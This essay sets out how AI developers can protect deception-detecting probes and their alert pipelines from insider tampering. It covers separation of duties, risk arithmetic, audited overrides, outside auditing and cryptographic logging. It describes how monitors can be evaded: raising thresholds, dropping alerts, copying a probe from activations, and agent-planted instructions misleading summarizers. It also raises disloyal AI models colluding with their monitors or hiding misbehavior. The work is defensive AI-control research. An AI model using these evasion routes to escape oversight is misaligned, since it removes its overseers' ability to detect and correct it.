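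Compartmentalization gives each group only the information it needs, which limits what one person can learn and reveal, whereas separation of duties limits what they can do. Software can stop an authorized reader from forwarding a file, but NIST notes that this protection ends at the system's boundary. A linear probe for one layer is only a few thousand numbers, so someone could copy it by photographing a screen.

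The catalog leaves some details for each organization to specify, including which actions need two people. A developer could therefore follow the rule on dual authorization and still let one engineer change a probe's threshold, because its list omits threshold changes.

### The evidence from outside AI

The usual argument for these rules is that two or more authorized people are much less likely to conspire than one is to misbehave alone. *CC Separation of Duties*, the Missouri Office of Administration's guidance for state agencies, makes this argument. The claim is plausible, but the guidance presents it as a principle, not a measurement. Some operators apply the principle very strictly. Aerospace Corporation's *AU-9(5)* describes a rule for spacecraft that requires two authorized people to be present whenever anyone uses command-level access.

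Few studies measure how well these practices work. Martin and Mercer (2025) write in *I'm Sorry Dave* that many practices in personnel security have "only a limited basis in empirical evidence", and they call the field immature compared with cyber security. They are writing about managing insider risk in general, not two-person approval. Two-person approval would be hard to test because organizations rarely assign security rules at random and prevented crimes leave no record.

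*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* lists several cases in which one trusted person did serious damage. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, gave counterintelligence to a hostile state, and Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, denied the city administrative control over parts of its own network. The Childs case is closer to the risk for a monitor because the harm came from one person's control of a system. Most of the other cases involved people who took or revealed secrets they could already read, and requiring two people to approve system changes would not have stopped them.

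These cases became famous when protection failed, so they are a biased sample and don't show how often divided duties succeed. Support for applying these rules to probes therefore comes from long practice, a sensible argument about collusion, and some arithmetic that depends heavily on its assumptions.

### How much a second approver helps

Suppose that five people can approve changes to a probe, and that each has a 2% chance of secretly working for an attacker. Whether one of them is disloyal has no bearing on the others. If any one can act alone, the monitor is safe only if all five are loyal, so the risk is

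1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

If two must agree, a single disloyal approver can't make the change. The chance that exactly one is disloyal is 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴, or 9.2%, and subtracting this leaves

1 − 0.98⁵ − 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.38%

The second signature makes the risk 25 times smaller. Requiring a third would reduce it to about 0.008%.

Now suppose that all five report to one manager, who also has a 2% chance of being disloyal and can make any of them sign. The risk with two signatures becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0038, or about 2.4%, six times the earlier risk. Requiring a third signature barely helps, because the manager can obtain it too, so the risk can't fall below 2%. Even if each loyal approver refuses the manager's order half the time, the chance that at least two of the five sign is still 82%, and the total risk is 2.0%.

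The shared manager is like a failure common to all the probes in an ensemble. The remedy is to recruit approvers who don't all depend on the same person. Suppose three approvers report to one manager and two to another, and each change needs a signature from both groups. Counting the managers, four people in the first group and three in the second could supply a bad signature. This arrangement restores nearly all of the benefit, with a risk of (1 − 0.98⁴) × (1 − 0.98³), or 0.46%.

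Loyal approvers can also sign a harmful change without noticing the harm. If the second approver overlooks 40% of such changes, one disloyal colleague can often get a change approved, and the risk is 4.1%. If that colleague can ask each of the other four in turn until someone signs, the risk rises to 8.4%, almost as high as with no second signature. Choosing the second approver at random and recording every refusal would prevent the colleague from asking around until someone signs.

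| Rule for five approvers | Risk of a harmful change |
|---|---|
| Any one can act alone | 9.6% |
| Two must agree, all independent | 0.38% |
| Two must agree, but share a manager who can make them sign | 2.4% |
| One from each of two groups with separate managers | 0.46% |
| Two must agree, but the second overlooks 40% of harmful changes | 4.1% |

The 2% is invented, and nobody knows the true figure for AI companies, but a developer could measure how often approvers overlook a problem. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes slipping deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents into the queue and counting how many the human approvers reject. US airport security already tests screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their live X-ray displays. The researchers caution that people who suspect a test behave differently,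 so the results probably look better than everyday performance.

### Dividing the work on a probe

Several people handle a probe between the training of a model and the closing of an alert. The first are the model's trainers, who need the training data, the code and the model's weights. They don't need a held-out probe's weights or scores, so least privilege would deny them access to both.

Someone then has to write and label the examples used to train the probe to detect deception. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in work at Anthropic that an insider could corrupt a safety classifier through its training data, and they suggest that AI companies restrict access to that data. If a language model writes the labels, companies should also restrict who can edit its instructions, since anyone who can edit them can change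 the labels. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* points out that a rogue person or model could corrupt the AI-based evaluators in a training pipeline, and a labeling model is open to the same attack.

Different people should write the probe's training set and the test set used to decide whether the probe is good enough. If one person writes both, they can leave the same kind of loyalty out of each, and the probe will still pass with excellent scores. The test set's author should work from a written definition of the bad behavior, not from the training examples.

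Fitting the probe is the easiest step to check. A second person who runs the same data through the same model and fits a logistic regression should get almost exactly the same weights. A mismatch would show that somebody had changed the data, the settings or the result. Both people need permission to record the model's activations, but not to alter the model. This check can't establish whether the data was labelled honestly.

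Holding a probe's weights is harder to separate from other work. If the probe runs inside the system that serves the model, the engineers who maintain that system can probably read its weights. A developer can avoid this by saving prompts and scoring them later on machines that only the monitoring team controls, though this delays the scores. NIST recommends separate processing domains for this purpose because they let a person have wide permissions in one domain and none in another.

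Whoever installs the probe can weaken it just by changing its settings, so any change that loosens them should need two signatures. The signatures must come from personal accounts, since a team that shares one login can't prove that two people signed. NIST warns that shared accounts reduce accountability.

An installed probe may also fail to run. NIST advises arranging filters between secure networks in a single line that all data must pass through, because parallel arrangements make it possible to bypass a filter or never start it. A probe that scores copies of requests in the background has the same weakness. The monitoring team can compare the number of scores with the request count from a system that the installers don't control, such as billing. If billing records a million requests and the probe produced 940,000 scores, someone has to explain the 60,000 missing scores.

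Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of internal AI activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, after software has filtered the flags and AI models have summarized them. An insider who controls the filter can keep an alert from being reviewed by giving it a low priority, without having to silence it. The filter's instructions therefore need as much protection as the probe, and a reviewer should also read a random sample of the flags that the filter put aside.

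People who read a monitor's alerts see its verdicts, so they shouldn't train the model it watches. They also shouldn't handle alerts about their own work. Truyo's *AU.L2-3.3.9* reproduces NIST's reasoning on a similar point, that people with privileged access to a system that audits them may stop its logging or alter its records.

The rules for silencing an alert should be stricter than the rules for acting on one. In an incident Pistillo and colleagues recount, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but 2.5 hours passed before anyone stopped the run. Requiring a second signature to stop it could only have lengthened the delay. A sensible arrangement lets any one reviewer pause an agent or tighten a threshold, but requires two people, one of them from outside the affected team, to close a serious alert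 or loosen a threshold. One disloyal or careless reviewer can then cause needless interruptions, but those are visible and usually reversible.

The table matches these divisions to the rungs of the ladder of insider access.

| Rung | A person who does this | Must not also do this |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Design | Writes the monitoring design | Act as its only reviewer |
| 2. Weights | Holds a secret probe's weights | Train the model |
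| 3. Verdicts | Reads alerts | Train the model, or handle alerts about their own work |
| 4. Probe data | Writes or labels the probe's training examples | Build the test set that the probe must pass |
| 5. Model training | Trains the model | See the held-out monitor's scores, or have the final say on which monitors affect the reward |
| 6. Pipeline | Installs the probe or changes its settings | Give the second signature, or manage the logs |
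| 6. Pipeline | Closes or mutes alerts | Belong to the team that the alerts concern |
| 7. Authority | Manages the model's trainers | Manage the monitoring team, or decide its pay and promotions |

A company doesn't need a separate team for every row. One group could train the model, a second could build the probe and hold its weights, and a third could install it and read alerts. Someone outside all three could write the test set. Many monitoring teams may be too small even for that. Under Missouri's guidance, agencies that can't separate roles should compensate with closer auditing and stronger personnel security. For a probe, the equivalent would be to have an outsider repeat the fit and reread closed alerts.

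### What the AI Integrity proposals offer probes

The most detailed proposals for dividing work on an AI company's own detectors concern the filters that remove poisoned examples from a model's training data. In *AI Integrity*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne write that an insider can sabotage such a filter by replacing it with a less accurate one or by interfering with its development so that it never becomes accurate. They call interference through the filter's own training data a "meta poisoning attack" because the weakened filter then lets poisoned data through to the main model.

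One proposal is to divide the stages of filtering among different teams so that no insider understands the whole pipeline. For example, one team might look for spam and another for messages hidden in innocent text. Other proposals are to have several people approve each update to the filters, keep tamper-proof logs of every change, and plant samples that a working filter should catch. Changes to datasets and releases of new models would need similar approval, with an independent check that the model in use is the one that people approved.

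Multi-party approval works for probes with little change. A probe is a small file with few settings, and both of the attacks on filters have direct equivalents for probes. The approvers can't read a million training passages, but they can approve the labeling instructions, inspect a random sample, and compare the new probe's recall with the old one's on a test set they didn't write. The main difficulty is the number of approvals, because a probe may need refitting whenever the model changes. If a developer refitted five probes for each of 50 model versions a year, its approvers would have to sign 250 updates, and people who sign that often may stop looking closely.

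Compartmentalization is a poorer fit for a single probe. Different teams can own the stages of a filtering pipeline, but a probe is one list of weights, and half of that list is useless on its own. Compartmentalization suits an ensemble better. Each team could build one detector without seeing the others, so an insider on one team would know only part of what they had to evade.

Secrecy also protects a filter better than it protects a probe, because an outsider trying to get poisoned data past a hidden filter has to guess how it works, while an insider with access to the activations can fit a copy of an ordinary probe. Restricting access to the probe's weights is therefore not enough without also restricting access to the activations, which interpretability researchers need for their daily work. A developer could give most researchers the activations of older models and reserve those of the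 newest model for a smaller group, although this would slow the research that produces better probes.

NIST's definition of independence also needs adjusting for probes. It calls filters between secure networks independent if they use different code and libraries, such as two image filters from different vendors. That protects against a bug in one library but not against problems from shared labels, so a probe team has to check first that the data is independent.

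In August 2025, NIST revised its catalog of security controls to improve the security and reliability of software updates and patches (NIST, 2025). No comparable guidance covers how two people should approve a new probe or what evidence they should review first.

### When one AI model works for both teams

Separation of duties traditionally divides work between people, but people no longer do all of it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and about 30,000 AI agents were working there at any one time in August 2026. If the training and monitoring teams both delegate to copies of the same model, that model may write the training code, label the probe's data and summarize the alerts. If the model is disloyal, it could be doing the work on both sides even when two loyal employees sign every change.

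Like approvers who share a manager, two copies of a model are not independent, since a backdoor or secret loyalty in one is also present in the other. Pistillo and colleagues warn that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch or collude with them. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* notes that most US government definitions of an insider refer to a person, so programs based on them may not cover AI models at all.

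A developer can partly address the problem by treating all copies of a model as one insider when assigning roles. A model that helps train its successor could not then label data for the successor's probe or sort alerts about the successor. The monitoring team would have to use another company's model, or an older and weaker one, and accept some loss of quality.

Pistillo and colleagues also propose that companies list the decisions they will always reserve for people. Their examples of important decisions include approving costly training runs, deploying a model and weakening the oversight of AI agents. Changes to a probe's threshold, training data and alert filter could go on the same list. But human approval adds little if the approver relies on an AI summary of the change, so the approver needs the actual settings and test results.

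### Slower work and concentrated knowledge

Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their measures greatly reduce productivity, which discourages companies from adopting them. Compartments in particular can lower the quality of the filters, because people who see only one stage can't correct problems that arise between stages. Similarly, in an ensemble of five probes, someone has to be able to see all five sets of results to discover that the probes all miss the same cases.

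One way to limit delays is to reserve the slow procedures for a short list of actions. If only changes that loosen the monitor need two-person approval, most experiments and all changes that tighten it can proceed as fast as before. Another way is to let AI do more of the checking. *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* describes a hypothetical AI that reads every command an engineer enters. It blocks the most suspicious commands until a colleague has looked at them, and marks less suspicious ones for later review without interrupting anyone. Such a system could cover far more activity than human approvers can, but insiders might tamper with it too, so changes to its settings would need the same two-person approval.

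The loss of quality is harder to avoid. An outside evaluator could run all the detectors on one test set and tell the teams only how many cases every detector missed. Each team would learn about the gap without learning about the other detectors, but the evaluator would know more about the monitoring system than anyone else.

The second cost that Banerjee and Aarne mention is that compartments concentrate power in the few people who understand the whole pipeline. This is a serious problem for secret probes, because enlarging that group makes approval safer but the secret less safe. A larger pool allows rotation and makes it harder for an insider to arrange a friendly second signature, but each person who rotates in also learns the secret and could leak it. If each person has an independent 2% chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one is disloyal is 5.9% among three people and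 18% among ten.

Developers can ease this conflict by separating knowledge of a probe from the authority to change it. Approvers can judge an update by its results on a trustworthy test set, without seeing the probe's weights, and the custodians who hold the weights don't need the power to install anything. A disloyal custodian could still leak the probe but couldn't replace it. A disloyal approver could support a bad change, but wouldn't know enough about the current probe to tell outsiders exactly how to evade it.

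### Executives who can overrule the monitoring team

All of these divisions end at the top of the company. In the example, two groups with separate managers had a risk of 0.46%. If both managers answer to an executive who can order them to sign, and who has a 2% chance of being disloyal, the risk returns to 2.4%. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's emissions fraud as evidence of what can happen when power is concentrated and unaccountable. None of those companies was evading an AI monitor, but in each case internal controls did not stop serious misconduct.

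Removing the power to override the monitoring team isn't a good answer either, because the team can make mistakes and its members can be disloyal. San Francisco had trouble with Terry Childs because his superiors couldn't readily overrule him. A head of monitoring who could block every release without anyone being able to intervene would hold much of the power that the system was supposed to divide.

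NIST's compromise is the audited override. An organization decides in advance which roles may bypass a control and under what conditions, such as a threat to human life or to a critical mission, and the system records each use. An executive could still override a probe in an emergency, but the record would have to reach someone the executive can't dismiss, such as independent board members, a regulator or an outside reviewer. The override could also expire after a few days unless one of those people renewed it.

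An executive may be able to weaken monitoring without using the override or changing the probe's code. They could cut the monitoring team's budget, replace its leader, move the team under the head of training, or redefine a certain kind of loyalty as intended behavior. A company that took the threat seriously would treat these actions as changes to the monitor and report them to the same outside readers.

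NIST recommends that organizations disable the accounts of people who pose a significant risk once there is reliable evidence, and that system administrators, managers, lawyers and personnel staff coordinate to do so. If an alert concerns an executive, though, all of those people work for that executive in most companies. The procedure therefore needs a named person outside the executive's chain of command who can order the account disabled, and administrators who know beforehand that they may obey that order.

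### Outside scrutiny of a secret probe

If the only effective check on an executive comes from outside the company, outsiders need to know whether the monitor works. Secrecy makes that difficult, because a company could claim to have an excellent probe when it has a poor one or none, and the public couldn't tell.

Giving outside auditors shallow access doesn't solve the problem. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data. A team that could only send the model questions, which is all most outside auditors can do, failed. To judge a probe, outsiders would presumably need at least the model's activations and the freedom to choose test cases.

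Conventional security rules make this difficult. One of NIST's optional controls bars people outside an organization from privileged access, but it allows the organization to give contractors and guest researchers the status of employees. Embedded assessors, who work inside AI companies but answer to other organizations, are one use of this idea. Each assessor is another person who could leak the probe, but that risk is worth accepting if the main concern is the company's own leadership.

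Monitors could also come from an independent source. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a government could buy AI systems from several developers and have its employees use them to check one another's work. Someone who plants a secret loyalty at one company is unlikely to have planted the same one at its competitors, so this is a good defense against a single corrupt insider. It is a weaker defense against honest mistakes, because models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. It also works only if several developers have similar ability and no attacker has reached them all.

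A text monitor from another supplier needs only transcripts, but an independent probe needs activations, which exist only inside the developer's systems. An outside group could bring its own labeled examples and code into those systems, fit a probe there and take away only the results. The developer's staff would still control the machines and could present a clean model for testing, so the group would need proof that it was examining the model in use.

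The essay *Closed-Source Evaluations* proposes that interpretability researchers sell new tools only to trustworthy evaluators, who would use them as tripwires on the most advanced models. The evaluators would tell a developer that its model had failed but not why. Like holding out a monitor, this is meant to keep the developer from training against the tool. Without the reason for a failure, the developer would have to look for the underlying problem.

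Evaluators would have to limit the number of attempts, as with any held-out check, because a developer could otherwise keep submitting versions until one passed. Their results would also have to be accurate, because a developer that receives an unexplained failure can't tell a hidden loyalty from a false alarm, and it can't contest the result or repair the fault efficiently. Evaluators could reduce this problem by giving the full evidence in confidence to a regulator, which could judge the dispute without showing the evidence to the developer. They could also publish their reasons after retiring the probe.

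A reader of the essay objected that evaluators lack the power to do any of this because they depend on the goodwill of the companies they test. The reader doubted that evaluators could announce a failure without regulation "with serious teeth" behind them. The essay leaves open who would monitor the evaluators, and its argument relies only on the guess that watching them is easier than building an interpretability tool that survives training against it. Watching them may be easier, but a secret evaluator has the same weakness as a secret monitoring team. A few people know how the test works, an attacker has good reason to recruit one of them, and a pass from a corrupt evaluator would look the same as a pass from an honest one.

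## Cryptographic methods for making tampering with a monitor visible

Outsiders need records they can check to tell a corrupt evaluator from an honest one. Cryptography can make it hard for anyone, even the people who keep those records, to falsify them unnoticed. Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorized modification, and apply the idea to a model's weights, its training data and the machines that train and run it. They ask for tamper-proof logs, but most cryptographic tools can reveal changes but not prevent them.

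### One request on its way to a reviewer

Suppose a request produces the activation from the three-number example, which scored 1.0 against a threshold of 0.8. An insider who controls any one of the six steps between the model's weights and the reviewer's decision can keep the request from getting attention.

| Step | What an insider could do | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Show reviewers one model and serve another | A fingerprint of the approved weights; proof from the hardware of what it loaded |
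| Activations | Read the wrong layer, or give the probe numbers from a harmless request | Re-running the request on another machine |
| Probe | Replace its weights or switch it off | A commitment to the probe; a gap in the log of scores |
| Threshold | Raise it from 0.8 to 1.2 | A commitment that includes the threshold |
| Alert | Drop it on the way, or delete it afterward | Canary tests; linked records |
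| Human review | Close the alert unread, or change the decision later | Signed decisions; canary tests that should reach a reviewer |

### Committing to a secret probe

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, or hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash. Changing the threshold in a probe's file from 0.8 to 1.2 produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. An auditor who noted the hash in March can hash the file again in June to see whether anyone has changed it. A match shows that the file is the same, but not that the server is using it.

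Publishing the plain hash of a secret probe would be a mistake, because insiders could use it to test guesses about the probe. Suppose the file stores rounded weights, and an insider who has refitted the probe is unsure only of the layer and the threshold. With 80 layers and 1,000 plausible thresholds, there are 80,000 combinations, which a computer can hash in seconds. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes a way for developers to prove how they trained a model, gives the same warning about the model's weights. Rounded weights have so few possible values that an auditor who suspected a particular row could confirm the guess.

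The remedy is to add a random number, the salt, before hashing:

c = H(probe, r)

Here H is the hash function, "probe" is the complete file with its weights, layer and threshold, and r is a random 256-bit salt. The developer publishes the commitment c and keeps the file and r secret. Nobody can test a guess about the probe without also guessing r. When the developer later shows an auditor the file and r, the auditor recomputes the hash and checks that it matches c.

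According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a commitment must be hiding, meaning that c reveals nothing about the file, and binding, meaning that the developer can't open the same c to two different files. In the paper's example, an insurance company could pass an audit and then quietly switch to another model. If the company has committed to the audited model, it can't pass off a substitute as the original.

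In the paper's workflow, the company sees the audit data before it commits to a model. If a developer did the same with a probe, it could try many versions and commit to one that happens to pass. It could also publish 50 commitments and later open only the one with the best results. Auditors can prevent both by requiring one numbered commitment per model version, published before anyone in the company sees the test cases. Each replacement probe then needs a new commitment with a fresh salt.

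These methods don't show that the probe works. If an insider mislabeled one kind of loyalty in the training data, every hash will still match and the probe will miss that loyalty. A commitment reveals only changes made after it, so reviewers have to examine the data and test the probe beforehand.

### Proving a score without showing the probe

An auditor may want evidence that a particular score came from the committed probe while the probe is still secret. A zero-knowledge proof can provide this because it convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) treats such proofs as a basic building block, alongside signatures and commitments.

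A linear probe suits this technique well. One step in *zkLLMPoT* proves that a hidden, committed vector has a stated inner product with a public vector, and a linear probe's score, w · h + b, is an inner product plus a constant. Computing the score takes a few thousand multiplications, while running the model takes billions. A developer could therefore limit the proof to the probe's calculation, but the auditor would then need another way to check that h came from the real model.

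Disclosing many exact scores would also reveal the probe. Each score gives an equation in the probe's unknown weights and constant, so someone who knows the activations could solve for a probe with 4,096 weights from 4,097 suitable scores. The developer should encrypt the scores in any log that insiders can read, or prove only whether each score was above the threshold.

### Signatures and chained records

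A hash doesn't show who wrote a record. To show that, the writer signs the record with a private key, and anyone can check this digital signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this record. It doesn't prove that the record is true, and anyone who steals the key can produce valid signatures.

The machine that computes a monitor's scores should sign them with a key that the people and agents being monitored can't access. A 2026 LessWrong post, *the agents used better integrity primitives than their …*, similarly recommends that software outside an AI agent's control sign the record of each action, so that the agent never holds the signing key.

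Signatures can also protect human decisions. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists problems investigators face, including unclear human approvals and mismatches between the approved action and the one that followed. If a reviewer signs the hash of the alert along with the word "closed", nobody can later attach that decision to a different alert, although the signature can't show whether the reviewer read the alert.

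In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had found weaknesses in some deployed cryptography. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, are unaffected. A developer signing records that must remain convincing for years therefore has good reason to use those standards now.

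Signing each record separately doesn't reveal a deletion, since the remaining signatures are all still valid. A hash chain addresses this by including the previous hash in each new one:

hₜ = H(recordₜ, hₜ₋₁)

If someone alters or removes record 500 in a hash chain, its hash and every later hash change. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) uses such a chain for a model whose weights keep changing, and proves that an auditor who checks the latest hash has checked the whole history.

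That guarantee depends on where the auditor got the latest hash. An insider who controls the log can rewrite record 500 and recompute every later hash, which takes a computer seconds even for a million short records. They can also delete the last hundred records, leaving a shorter chain with no broken links. Both changes become visible if someone outside holds a recent hash. If the developer sends one out every hour, the insider has at most an hour to rewrite a record unnoticed.

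The LessWrong post adds two precautions. One is an independent timestamp, in which an outside service signs the hash together with the time it arrived. The other is forward security, which means the signing machine regularly replaces its key and erases the old one, so someone who breaks in can't forge earlier records.

### Merkle trees and public logs

With a simple chain, an auditor must process every later record to check one old record. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The developer hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains.

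With four records A, B, C and D, the root is

H(H(H(A), H(B)), H(H(C), H(D)))

To prove that A is in the log, the developer supplies A, the hash of B, and the joint hash of C and D. The auditor hashes A, combines the result with the hash of B, combines that result with the joint hash of C and D, and checks that the final hash matches the published root. The proof needs two hashes because the tree has two levels above the records.

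A Merkle tree over a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records has 20 levels, so proving that one record is in the log takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Sending the hashes of all the records would take more than 33 million bytes. Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof.

The best-known use of this design is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. *Right to History* (2026) reports that it now protects billions of certificates. These logs provide proofs that a record is present, as well as consistency proofs, which show that today's log contains all of yesterday's records in the same order. A developer could run a similar log for a monitor without publishing anything sensitive, since outsiders need only the root, which takes up 768 bytes a day if published hourly.

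Someone other than the developer has to keep those roots. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points out that an append-only log run by a single operator still requires trust in that operator. A dishonest developer could keep two logs and show one to its board and the other to a regulator. Both logs would pass every consistency proof, and the board and regulator would discover the deception only if they compared roots. Publishing the roots where everyone can see them, such as in a newspaper or on a public blockchain, makes that comparison easy.

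A more basic problem is that an event may never be logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines hash chains, Merkle trees and a public blockchain to record what AI agents do. The system is meant to let outsiders verify the record without trusting the operator, but the paper explicitly does not guarantee that every event will reach the recorder.

This is a reason for a monitor to log every score, not just the alerts. If the log contains only alerts, a missing alert looks the same as a harmless request. When every numbered request must have a score, an insider who wants to hide an alert has to leave a visible gap or write a false score that an auditor can test. The developer could also hold back each reply until the log returns a signed receipt. But users would then get no replies whenever the log broke down, so engineers would be under pressure to add a way around the receipt requirement.

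### Storage and hardware

A hash chain can reveal that someone deleted an alert, but it can't restore the alert. Write-once storage blocks attempts to alter or erase a record until a preset date, so investigators can still read what the monitor recorded. However, it also preserves false records, and an administrator may be able to redirect new records elsewhere. Keeping a copy with another organization reduces the risks of diversion and physical destruction.

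Specialized hardware can also protect the log itself. *Right to History* describes an earlier design, attested append-only memory, that adds a small append-only log to the components a system has to trust. This design slowed the system by only about 4%.

Hardware attestation helps an auditor check which software and model a server actually loaded, which a file's hash alone cannot show. As the server starts, a security chip hashes the software and signs the result with a key that stays inside the chip. The auditor compares the signed hash with the approved one. If the approved software then hashes the model and the probe before loading them, the attestation can cover those files too.

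Attestation can also keep a probe secret from the engineers who run the servers. The custodians encrypt the probe and release the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation matches the approved software. But an attestation covers what the server loaded, so it may not reveal an attack that takes over the software later. It also does not cover requests that an insider sends to a different server, and it requires trust in the chip's manufacturer.

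### Protecting the recorder and the display

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), which argues for treating all of this as a security problem. It starts from recent incidents in which AI systems pursued goals their supervisors would not have approved, including hacking other companies. Current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding such behavior from human reviewers, and in these incidents they left plenty of evidence in their written reasoning and in logs, which made the behavior much easier to notice.

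Rein's concern is that this evidence helps against an adversarial agent only if the agent can't interfere with it. Developers should therefore treat everything an agent produces, including its reasoning and actions, as untrusted input. They should also protect the systems that record and display this material as carefully as the systems that hold passwords or model weights.

Including the display is important because a reviewer can get a false picture of the log even when every hash matches. This can happen if the viewing software hides certain lines, or if an AI model that summarizes the log follows instructions that the agent wrote there. The reviewer's software therefore needs its own approved hash, and reviewers need a way to read the original record.

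The LessWrong post draws on an old standard that security software must resist tampering, run every time and be small enough for people to verify. A linear probe and its logging code could plausibly be small enough to verify. The serving system around them is far larger, which is a reason to keep the signing and logging code separate from it.

### Re-running a sample of requests

An auditor can test logged scores by recomputing a random sample of them. The developer saves each request and reply, along with the exact model version. The auditor runs the sampled text through that version on a separate machine, applies the committed probe and compares the new scores with the logged ones. If an insider has falsified 1% of the scores, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one falsified score. If the insider has falsified a single score out of a million, the chance is 0.03%.

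The developer must not know in advance which records the auditor will re-run. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking language models that run on many different owners' computers, first makes everyone commit to their results. It then draws the sample using random values that nobody could predict but anyone can verify. A monitor's auditor could do the same by waiting for the day's Merkle root before choosing records.

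*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) notes that a dishonest operator can commit to activations that the model never produced. To check for this, its protocol picks a random path from an output of the network back to the input. At each point on the path, the verifier checks that the activation follows from the model's weights and the activations feeding into it. The verifier checks only a small part of the calculation, but the operator can't predict which part.

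Researchers have developed activation fingerprints that tolerate small numerical differences. Storing the activations themselves would take enormous space, and an ordinary hash would change completely if an honest re-run differed in the last few digits. *DiFR* (2025) makes its fingerprints by compressing activations with random projections. It also checks the generated tokens against a trusted copy of the model. The token check distinguished a model with weights rounded to 4 bits from the original within 300 tokens, with an AUROC above 0.999. *TOPLOC* (2025) uses another noise-tolerant fingerprint and detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in its experiments. Checking a fingerprint was much faster than generating the original reply.

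These methods were designed for customers who suspect that a provider is serving a cheaper model. Giving a model a secret loyalty might change its weights much less than rounding them to 4 bits does, so the published detection rates may not apply.

### How much honest scores vary

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the calculation can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and a different batch size can change the order of the additions. The same request may then produce slightly different activations.

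*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, September 2026) measured how much this affects probes in three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It used batches of 4, 8 and 16 requests and three number formats. Float32 is the most precise, with 32 bits per number. Float16 and bfloat16 use 16 bits, and bfloat16 rounds more coarsely. Khatri trained each of 768 probes under one configuration, to recognize either spam messages or the sentiment of film reviews, and tested it under the others. The probes read four layers, at the last token of the prompt or at the 5th, 10th or 20th generated token.

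Changing only the batch size in bfloat16 altered the activations by about 1% in the two larger models, yet this rarely affected a verdict. At the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed across all the comparisons, or about one in 1,300. Later tokens were less stable:

| Token the probe reads | Verdicts that changed | When the generated text matched | When the text differed | Average change in accuracy |
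|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
| 5th generated | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

Most of the verdict changes came from differences in the generated text. When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the text then continues differently. With bfloat16, changing the batch size produced different tokens by the 20th token in a quarter of the cases. With float32, it changed no tokens and none of the 201,960 verdicts.

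Most of this instability did not show up in accuracy because the changes largely offset each other. At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other. Two runs could have nearly the same accuracy while disagreeing about thousands of cases, so an auditor has to compare verdicts case by case.

### Setting a tolerance

An auditor checking a monitor's verdicts should feed the saved text back into the model instead of generating a new reply. Suppose the auditor re-runs 10,000 cases in bfloat16 with a different batch size. At Khatri's rates, even without tampering, a probe reading the 20th token would give about 363 mismatched verdicts if the auditor generated new replies, but about 28 if the text matched. A few dozen falsified verdicts could go unnoticed among 363 mismatches but would be conspicuous among 28.

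For a probe that reads the end of the prompt, rounding would cause about 14 mismatches in 10,000. If these occur independently, a limit of 25 would wrongly implicate an honest system about 0.3% of the time. The direction of the mismatches is a stronger test. Rounding should remove about as many flags as it adds when both runs use the same number format. If the log recorded all 14 mismatches as harmless and the re-run flagged them, the probability of this happening by chance would be one in 16,384.

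The size of each difference matters as well. If honest re-runs typically move a probe's scores by 0.02, a logged score of 0.79 and a re-run score of 0.82 are consistent with rounding, even though they fall on opposite sides of a threshold of 0.8. Rounding would not explain a logged score of 0.30 and a re-run score of 0.95. *IMMACULATE* (2026) uses the same contrast to check a model's outputs, because honest rounding errors follow a stable pattern, while a substituted model causes larger and more regular deviations. Only the scores need a tolerance, since the probe's weights and threshold are stored in a file and their hash has to match exactly.

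Scoring in float32 could remove the need to allow for verdicts that change on a re-run. The original score and the re-run must both use float32, because 0.12% of verdicts at the prompt still differed between float32 and bfloat16. A developer could serve users in bfloat16 and later compute an official score in float32 from the saved text. Float32 takes more memory, and Khatri had to move the two larger models to a bigger graphics processor to use it.

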